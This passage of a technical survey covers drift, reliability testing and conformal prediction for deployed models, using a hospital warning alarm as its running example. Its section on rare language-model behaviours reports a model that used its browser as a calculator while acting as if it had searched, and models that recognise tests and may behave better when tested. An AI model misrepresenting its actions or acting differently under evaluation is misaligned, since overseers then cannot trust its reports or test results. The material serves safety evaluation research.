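If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stayed the same, a fixed model would have the same expected error at any age. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data cannot fully explain, is therefore misleading. They excluded series in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, but its relation to the inputs can change without any visible change in the series. Their results are better evidence that the same change in the data can ruin one model without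 harming another. A hospital therefore has to back-test the model it intends to use, because looking at the data is not enough.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled six prediction tasks with dated examples. They trained models on the earlier years and compared performance on cases from those years not used for training with performance on later years. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the figure is the probability, in percent, that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives.

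| Task | Years covered | Same years as training | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in US yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
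| Field of a scientific preprint, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but these six results give an average of 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the initial figures. The 18-point drop for hospital deaths is imprecise because results varied with a standard deviation of 9 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Averages also hide bad periods. The later years in the two medical tasks consist of two three-year blocks, and the figure for deaths was 65.8 in the worse block.

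The researchers also tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training, many of them designed for changing data, but none was consistently better. A method that makes the model's internal features similar across periods raised the result for deaths from 72.9 to 78.0 but lowered the result for readmissions from 61.3 to 57.3.

Neither study shows how common ageing is. Yao and colleagues accepted only tasks with a substantial and gradual drop, which inflates the average drop. Vela and colleagues kept only series without abrupt changes and models that performed well at first. The intensive-care score that Kopanitsa followed in real use lost only four points on the measure used above for deaths.

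The hospital can back-test its alarm by computing the miss rate for each quarter since the last training date. The fastest rise gives a rough estimate of the drift rate, the most that the miss rate can change from one urgent case to the next. Sampling error makes this estimate rough. With 500 urgent cases per quarter and a true miss rate of 4%, the standard error for a single quarter is about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point rise between two quarters may be due to chance.

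### What a back-test cannot show

A back-test covers only the changes that happened during its period. No test on the hospital stays of 2018 and 2019 could have shown what the pandemic would do to Michigan's sepsis alarm in April 2020. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but in 2013 its estimate was twice the actual incidence. The direction of change may also reverse. In the yearbook task, models did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, even though the 1980s photos were closer to the training data.

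Pagliosa and Mello (2020), in *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory*, note that accuracy measured over a limited past gives no probabilistic guarantee that the performance will continue. An extra assumption can provide a guarantee, though a weak one. Suppose the hospital has measured the largest change in each of the last ten years and treats the years as exchangeable. The next year is then as likely as each of the past ten to have the largest change of all eleven, so the probability that it exceeds every previous year is 1 in 11, or 9%. To use the largest past change as a bound with 95% confidence, the hospital would need 19 past years. Ten or even 19 values are far too few to test whether the years are exchangeable.

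### The available assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption about change holds, and that the assumption should have an exact mathematical form and be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression was that very few assumptions used in domain adaptation met all three requirements. The assumption that λ is small fails the first requirement, because a doctor would not know how to judge it. The assumptions in this table are easier to discuss with people who know the hospital.

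| Assumption | What it allows the hospital to conclude | What would make the conclusion fail |
|---|---|---|
| The drift rate is at most 0.00001 per urgent case | A miss rate of 4% today will be at most 5% after 1,000 more urgent cases | A sudden change, such as a pandemic |
| The shift has a known form: only the age mix changes | The miss rate for the new mix follows from old outcomes and new ages | A drug that hides fever in one age group |
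| The miss rate follows a smooth trend | After quarterly rates of 3.4%, 3.6%, 3.8% and 4.0%, the next is probably near 4.2% | A jump or a reversal |
| A list of hypotheses contains the truth | The alarm meets its limit if it does so under every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out | A change that nobody put on the list |
| None | Adjusting the threshold after each outcome can hold the long-run average miss rate near 5% | Nothing in the data, but the conclusion does not cover any particular month |

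Assuming a known form of shift gives the strongest guarantee from the least data. The hospital can compute the effect of the new ward on the day it opens, before any new patient has an outcome. But this assumption excludes every other kind of change, whereas assuming a drift rate allows for changes from any cause as long as they are slow. The hospital can combine the two assumptions by correcting for age and assuming a drift rate for the miss rate within each age group.

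One option is to assume that the true conditions are on a known list of hypotheses. A car that keeps its distance until it has ruled out a wet road relies on this assumption. Bayesian methods also give each hypothesis a probability, which a guardrail can use to block risky actions. Another option is to assume that the data follow a smooth trend. Developers can then forecast whether a new model will outperform the old one, as SPIN does before it accepts an update.

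A guarantee that assumes nothing about how the data change is weak because it limits only the average error over time. If the accepted miss rate is 5%, an alarm that misses 10% of one thousand urgent cases and none of the next thousand meets that limit on average, even though patients in the first thousand faced twice the accepted risk.

### How many past cases to use

An assumed drift rate helps the hospital decide how many of its most recent urgent cases to average when it estimates today's miss rate. With few cases, the estimate depends heavily on luck, but with many, most of the cases are out of date.

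Let n be the number of cases in the average, called the window, and Δ the drift rate. If the cases are independent, the gap between the observed average and the average true miss rate in the window is at most c/√n with a probability that depends on c. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any miss rate, 95% confidence requires c = √(ln(2/0.05)/2) ≈ 1.36. The true rate at a case k steps back differs from today's by at most kΔ. Averaged over the window, this comes to about nΔ/2. The total error is therefore at most

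E(n) = c/√n + nΔ/2.

The first term falls with n and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives n^(3/2) = c/Δ, so the best window and its error are

n = (c/Δ)^(2/3) and E = 1.5 · c^(2/3) · Δ^(1/3).

For Δ = 0.00001, or one percentage point per 1,000 urgent cases, the best window is about 2,600 cases. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Cases in the window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
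|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 2,600 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 25.6 |

A hospital with 50,000 old cases should ignore almost all of them, and the error in its estimated miss rate will still be 4 percentage points. If it observes a miss rate of 4%, the true rate today may be as high as 8%, well above the limit.

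Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to cover miss rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. For an upper bound on a rate near 4%, the usual normal approximation gives c ≈ 0.32. The best window then shrinks to about 1,000 cases and the error to 1.5 percentage points. The upper bound would be 5.5%, still over the limit. Reducing the error to one point would require a drift rate below about 0.000003 per case, or 0.3 percentage points per 1,000 cases. All these figures are for today's miss rate. To cover the average over the next 1,000 cases, the hospital has to add as much as 1,000Δ/2 to the error, which is half a percentage point at the original drift rate.

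Because the error scales with the cube root of the drift rate Δ, halving the error requires a drift rate eight times lower. The hospital cannot slow the change in its patients, but it can collect cases faster. If eight similar hospitals pool their records, the same monthly change is spread over eight times as many cases, so Δ falls to an eighth and the error is halved. This works only if the alarm has the same miss rate in all eight hospitals and the rate changes in the same way.

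A window counts each case fully or not at all. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues instead weight two groups of cases, many old and a few new. They choose the model that minimises α·err_new + (1 − α)·err_old, where the weight α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the sample sizes and how much the groups differ. In their experiment on classifying opinions in text, intermediate weights did better than using only one group or counting all cases equally.

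### When nobody knows the drift rate

The same trade-off applies to learning. A developer who retrains the alarm has to compare a whole family of classifiers, so the sampling error is larger. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace the theory back to work by Bartlett and others in the early 1990s. In this theory, training on the last r cases gives a sampling error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of order rΔ, where ν, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and Δ is the most the whole data distribution can change from one case to the next. With the best r, the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). In 1998 Long completed the proof that this rate is achievable, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

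A limit on the whole distribution is a stricter assumption than the hospital needs. If patients' postcodes change but no classifier uses them, the change is harmless. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore replaced this limit in 2012 with one on the discrepancy, which measures a change only by its effect on the average errors of the classifiers under consideration.

All of these results require someone to know Δ in advance, which Mazzetto and Upfal call unrealistic. Their own algorithm does without it:

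1. Start with the most recent case as the window.
2. Compare the window with one twice as long, looking for the classifier whose average error differs most between the two.
3. If this largest difference is within a tolerance, double the window and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop and use the current window.

Doubling the window always reduces the sampling error. If the two windows give similar results, doubling cannot have added much drift error, so the longer window is at least as good. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the final error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, even though the algorithm never estimates the drift.

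This method chooses a window, but the hospital still does not know how large the error is, because the proven bound is 21 times a sampling term plus the unknown drift error. The algorithm also tolerates differences of up to four times the sampling term. Even if that term were as small as 1.36/√r, the algorithm would accept a difference of more than 10 percentage points between the last 2,500 cases and the last 5,000. That may be good enough for training a model, but not for certifying a limit of 5%. A later method, in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), estimates the sampling term from the data, which can tighten the bound. But no choice of window can reliably detect a sudden change that begins with today's patient, because it appears in only one case.

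### Small changes in a series of decisions

Drift can do more harm when a system makes many decisions in a row, such as adjusting a drug dose every hour. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and an episode is one course of treatment. Each step brings a reward between −R and R. The return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

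Suppose that from one episode to the next, the probabilities of what follows an action change by at most ε_P in total, and the expected reward by at most ε_R. Chandak and colleagues prove that the expected return of any fixed policy then changes by at most

L = γ·R·ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

per episode. A bound of this kind, which limits how fast a quantity can change, is called a Lipschitz bound. Take γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and unchanged rewards. Then L = 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. The return can only lie between −100 and 100, a range of 200, so after 21 episodes the bound no longer excludes anything.

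Chandak and colleagues show that the bound can be exact, but their example has a discount of 0, where the large first term vanishes. A simple example with a discount of 0.99 also comes close to the bound. A patient is certain to stay stable, with a reward of 1 at every step, so the return is 100. The environment then changes so that each step brings a 0.0005 probability of a permanent decline, after which every reward is −1. This counts as a change of 0.001, because one probability falls by 0.0005 and another rises by the same amount. The expected return drops by about 9.4, to 90.6, while the bound allows a drop of 9.9. The drop is this large because each decline also lowers the rewards at all later steps.

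Assuming a limit on how much the environment changes is therefore of little use over long horizons, unless the limit is so strict that the environment is almost stationary. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that the expected return of each policy follows a smooth curve over time, which developers can fit to past episodes. If performance stays the same, the curve is a horizontal line. The assumption is plausible for a robot whose motors gradually wear out, but not for one that has just been damaged or given new sensors. It also requires that the system's own past actions do not drive the change, which would exclude an alarm that alters how doctors treat their patients. Developers can check how well the curve fits past episodes, but they have to assume that it will continue.

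## Testing before release: how much evidence a low failure rate needs

Before release, developers can use the number of failures in a test to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use. Even if that is true, showing that a failure rate is very low takes more cases than anyone can collect.

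### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the hospital alarm catches all of n urgent cases. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of catching them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the alarm catches all of 59 urgent cases, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. To claim a miss rate of at most one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million urgent cases without a miss.

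A test that allows no failures is hard to pass. An alarm with a true miss rate of 4% is good enough for the hospital, but it has only a 9% chance of getting through 59 urgent cases without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses. With k misses in n cases, the exact binomial bound is the rate p for which k or fewer misses have a probability of 5%:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

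The hospital needs 93 test cases to support the 5% limit if the alarm misses one of them, and 124 if it misses two. The table gives the bound when the alarm misses exactly 4% of the test cases.

| Urgent cases | Misses | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 500 | 20 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5.2% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4.8% |

The hospital's test of 2,000 cases only just supports the limit, because 84 misses would have been too many. An alarm with a true miss rate of 4% would fail this test about one time in three. The hospital also has to set the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases until the bound dropped below 5%, an unsafe alarm would have more than a 5% chance of passing. The same problem arises when people monitor a system after release.

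### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers commonly allow critical software one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show that software meets this limit would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates.

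Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to show a low failure rate with less testing. One is to extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, but the models for this still need too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli found the assumption of independence problematic. Two hospital alarms trained on the same records, for example, would probably miss many of the same patients. The hospital would again need millions of cases to measure how often both fail together.

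Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in the same year. If every failure rate seems equally likely before the test, then after n cases without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

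In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

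By then the software would have changed many times, and a test supports a claim only about the version tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). Fulton, Hunt and colleagues call purely statistical certification intractable partly because even a slight modification means starting again (*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). They cite fatal accidents with the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car to show how dangerous it is to assume that a modified system is as safe as the original. Their objection is strong for a limit of one death in 100 million miles but weaker for the hospital's 5% limit, because a hospital can run each new version of the alarm on the same few thousand recorded cases, provided it did not use them to develop that version.

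### What prior evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test result. Bayesian inference normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior and assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to self-driving cars.

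Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's rate of fatal accidents is at most a tenth of the accepted limit. Let θ be this prior confidence, q the low rate and p the limit. If the test produces no accident, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at q and the rest just above p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

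For the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the engineers were only 50% sure beforehand, they would need 300 million miles, more than with no prior. The method therefore helps only people who already have good evidence of safety.

One fatal accident can leave the engineers with no confidence in their claim, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% at a rate of exactly zero, which the accident refutes. To make any claim after an accident, they need a further assumption, such as the lowest rate they consider credible. If they kept using the old prior, they would overstate their confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, likewise warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic claims. It also rejects safety claims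 based on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and Flynn had fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and recommended using them only to plan tests.

The hardest part is justifying the 90%. For a simple conventional program, the justification might come from a proof or a careful code review. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a similar case for a neural network, because failures are too easy to find. A good record from earlier versions could help, but only if the new version resembles them, which is also an assumption about shift.

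### The penalty for a shift

All these bounds describe the distribution that supplied the test cases. To extend them to another distribution, developers can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. A failure is an event, so for a fixed system

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the test + total variation distance.

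Suppose a test has shown a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the distance between the test distribution and the distribution in use is 0.02. The bound on the failure rate in use is then 2.0001%, about 20,000 times higher. The bound must be this high because 2% of the cases in use could be of a new kind on which the system always fails. For the distance to add only one in a million to the bound, the developers would have to know that the two distributions differ by at most that much, which is at least as hard to establish as the low failure rate itself.

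The penalty matters less for moderate failure rates. With a distance of 0.02, the hospital's upper bound rises from 4.8% to 6.8%. But the penalty is often much larger than the actual increase. When the geriatric ward raises the share of older patients among urgent cases from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2. The formula then allows a miss rate of 4% to rise as high as 24%, while the actual rate is 6%.

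A limit on how many times more common any kind of case can become suits rare failures better. If the limit is two, the failure rate can at most double, so one in a million becomes at most two in a million. But assuming such a limit rules out every kind of case that could not have appeared in the test, such as a new disease, however rare.

### Reweighting the test

If only the age mix changes, the hospital can reweight its old test results. The 2,000 urgent cases were 1,800 younger patients, with 54 misses, and 200 older ones, with 26. When the older group's share rises from 10% to 30%, each older patient gets a weight of 3 and each younger patient a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The weighted number of misses is 0.78 × 54 + 3 × 26 = 120, or 6% of the 2,000 cases.

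The price is precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on a few patients. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each case. It is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision.

| Older patients' share of urgent cases | Reweighted miss rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2,000 |
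| 30% | 6% | 1,385 |
| 50% | 8% | 720 |
| 90% | 12% | 247 |

The measure can overstate the precision of the estimate. At a share of 30%, a sample of 1,385 would give a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, but the true figure is 0.77 because older patients have both larger weights and more variable outcomes.

### Guarantees for larger systems

An alarm is one part of a hospital's response to an emergency. Bensalem and colleagues propose that engineers first analyse and test the complete system, largely in simulation, and then examine the learned component on its own. In the hospital, the first step would include finding out how often a nurse notices a deteriorating patient without an alert, and the second would bound the alarm's miss rate.

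In this method, the component's guarantee covers a neural network together with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system is in use. To build the monitor, engineers record the network's internal features for past cases, group similar cases, and enclose each group in a box. A box is good if the network was right about the cases in it and bad if the network was wrong. The monitor accepts a decision if its features fall into a good box and rejects it if they fall into a bad one.

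This requires two bounds, one on the error rate within each box and one on how reliably the monitor can tell whether a new case belongs in a box. Suppose a good box contains 1,000 independent new cases and no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate in that box is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If there are 100 such boxes and all their bounds must hold together with the same confidence, each bound rises to about 0.8%. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines the two kinds of bound to future work, so the method does not yet provide an overall guarantee.

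How a component's error rate affects the system's failure rate also depends on whether failures coincide. The component's average error rate is enough if its failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. But rain can hide a pedestrian from a car's camera and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. Bensalem and colleagues recommend error bounds for individual inputs in such cases, though these are harder to obtain.

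In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give a complete guarantee for a narrower problem. For a drone in the wind, for example, engineers know exactly how its next position and speed depend on the current ones and the wind, but they do not know how likely each gust is. They have only a sample of M recorded gusts.

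A program then searches for a barrier function h, which is positive in part of the safe region and never positive outside it. For every safe state and every recorded gust, the next value of h must be at least γ times the current one, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A drone that starts where h is positive then stays safe under all the recorded gusts. The sample has to be large enough for this to hold for most other gusts too. If h is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, it is enough that

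M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, the drone then stays safe for k steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For m = 20, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the engineers need about 46,000 gusts, and the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 50 steps is 95%. A more general theorem in the same paper allows other kinds of barrier function, but it covers only a single step from a state chosen in advance and, for a complexity of 20, requires about 1.1 million gusts.

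The engineers must know the equations of motion, and the gusts must be independent and keep the same distribution, though real gusts tend to come in clusters. A shift in the distribution weakens the guarantee more here than for a single decision because its effect accumulates over the steps. If the distribution of gusts moves by a total variation distance of 0.02, the bound on the risk per step rises from 0.001 to 0.021, and the guaranteed probability of 50 safe steps falls from 95% to 35%.

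In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, Ghosh and André check whether a system was safe during a period for which the log is noisy and incomplete. Their method needs no equations, only a program that can generate random runs of the system. To conclude that at least 99% of the runs compatible with the log are safe, they require odds of 100,000 to 1, which takes 1,145 runs without a violation. The 99% refers to the distribution from which the program draws its runs, which was uniform in their experiments and may differ from the real one.

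### Rare behaviours of language models

Language models handle so many requests that very low failure rates matter. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability may still occur thousands of times a day. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs. Developers can search for harmful prompts directly, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure does not show how likely it is.

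Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that almost never cause a failure. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and model how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, and assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, and under the power law it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1 in 60, although no prompt in the test came close to that probability.

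Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 50 on average. This accuracy may be enough to warn a developer, but not to certify a limit. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so their results concern only the difference in scale. They note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

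Another approach, used in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), is to concentrate the test on inputs where a model often fails, then give those inputs less weight in the estimate. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, the method achieved a standard error of about 1% of the estimated rate. The tester knows the weights because they chose how often to sample each input, whereas a hospital whose data have changed has to work them out.

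In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into several less rare ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply, they sample prompts, keep the fraction with the longest replies, generate similar prompts that produce replies at least that long, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth and 30% of the last group pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. They needed as few as 200 runs for an estimate.

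The method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of a reply, and *SCARCE* points out that violations of a safety policy have no natural scale. The prompts are also artificial, because a program assembles them from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and say the estimates do not show how common the behaviour is in deployment. Realistic examples of a rare behaviour are also hard to find. In a comparison of trained samplers, *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that first samples from the model until enough examples turn up.

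*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between test and use more directly. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before they looked at its post-release rates of misbehaviour.

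Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

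Changes in what users wrote explained little of this error. Williams and colleagues found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, the study used recent conversations. With older public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error across the three models rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The study also left out business customers and programmers who use the models through their own software, so it provides little evidence about them.

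Unlike the hospital alarm, a language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, conventional tests make its failure rate look lower than it is.

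Using real conversations in simulations does not solve the problem of sample size. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this. They add that this method will still miss failures that arise only with a new tool if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

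## Keeping the error rate near its target while the data change

When the hospital tests its alarm before release, it keeps the threshold fixed and estimates the miss rate. In conformal prediction, it instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and computes the threshold from past cases. The basic method assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable. Other versions allow for limited changes in the data, and one that adjusts the threshold after every outcome needs no assumption about how the data change.

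### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a prediction set, a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. The coverage of the method is how often the set does contain it. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay, and it wants ranges that are right for at least 80% of patients. It proceeds in three steps:

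1. Take n past cases that played no part in training (the calibration cases) and give each a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. Here the score is the size of the error in days.
2. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted error rate.
3. For a new patient, output every answer whose score is no higher than this value.

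Suppose the errors in nine calibration cases are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0 days. With α = 20%, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.5 days. If the model predicts a stay of six days for a new patient, the prediction set runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

The proof is short. The new patient also has a score, S_new, although nobody knows it yet. If the ten scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, S_new is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. It is no higher than the eighth smallest old score exactly when it takes one of the first eight places, which has a probability of 8/10. In general,

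P(S_new ≤ S_(k)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where S_(k) is the k-th smallest old score. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes larger errors and therefore gets wider ranges.

### A threshold for the alarm

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the method to warning systems. They calibrate only on cases that turned out to be dangerous, because only those can be missed. If the hospital has 99 urgent calibration cases, it can set the alarm's threshold at the fifth lowest of their risk scores. The next urgent patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold and causing a miss. The method works with as few as 19 urgent cases, while a test before release needs at least 59 to support the same limit.

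Conformal prediction needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, and the threshold from any one sample can be worse. With 99 cases, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its limit, as in the test before release, has to use the second lowest score as the threshold, which means more false alerts. Luo and colleagues argue that standard methods need a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the accepted miss rate, and that conformal prediction needs only 1/ε. But their figure for standard methods is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors. The rule of three, also a standard method, needs about 3/ε cases.

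The guarantee also allows failures to cluster. Each urgent patient has a 5% chance of being missed, but the misses may all fall in the same week. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet.

### Repairs for a limited change

The proof fails when the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place. The hospital's alarm misses more of the older patients because their risk scores are more often among the lowest. When the geriatric ward opens, a new urgent patient's score is more likely to take one of the bottom places, and the miss rate rises above the hospital's target. Which of three repairs the hospital can use depends on what it knows about the change.

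If the hospital knows how the inputs have changed, it can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) attributes the proof of this to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. As in the reweighted test, each patient's weight is the new frequency of their readings divided by the old one. The weights are 3 for older patients and 0.78 for younger ones, which gives 120 weighted misses out of 2,000. The hospital has to lower the threshold until the weighted misses plus the new patient's own weight make up at most 5% of the total. The new patient's weight is included because their score is unknown and might be another miss. For an older patient, the weighted misses can therefore be at most 97.

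Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this repair works only for covariate shift and requires knowing the ratio or estimating it very accurately.

If the hospital knows only that change is slow, it can give recent cases more weight. In 2023 Barber and colleagues bounded the resulting loss of coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that the bound depends on both the size of the drift and the weights. For independent cases it has a simple form:

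loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ wᵢ dᵢ.

Here wᵢ is calibration case i's share of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution of urgent patients' risk scores moves by at most 0.00001 per case. With equal weights on 2,000 cases, the average case is about 1,000 steps old, and the loss is at most two percentage points. If each case instead gets 1% less weight than the next, the average age falls to about 100 steps and the maximum loss to 0.2 points.

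However, old cases must not lose weight too quickly. If each case has over 5% less weight than the one after it, the new patient's unknown score alone carries more than 5% of the total weight, and the alarm has to sound for everyone.

The remaining repair covers any change up to a stated size. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots and aircraft. If the distribution of scores can move by a total variation distance of at most d, the hospital calibrates the alarm for a miss rate of α − d instead of α. With 2,000 urgent calibration cases, the threshold can lie above at most 99 of the risk scores if there is no shift, and at most 59 if d = 0.02.

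Once d reaches the accepted error rate, the method has to include every possible answer, so at a distance of 0.05 the alarm sounds for every patient. The relevant distance is the one between the distributions of scores. It is never larger than the distance between the distributions of patients and is often smaller. The geriatric ward shifts the distribution of patients by 0.2. It shifts the distribution of scores by at least 0.02, because the miss rate rises by two percentage points, but that shift may be much smaller than 0.2.

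### Adjusting the threshold after every case

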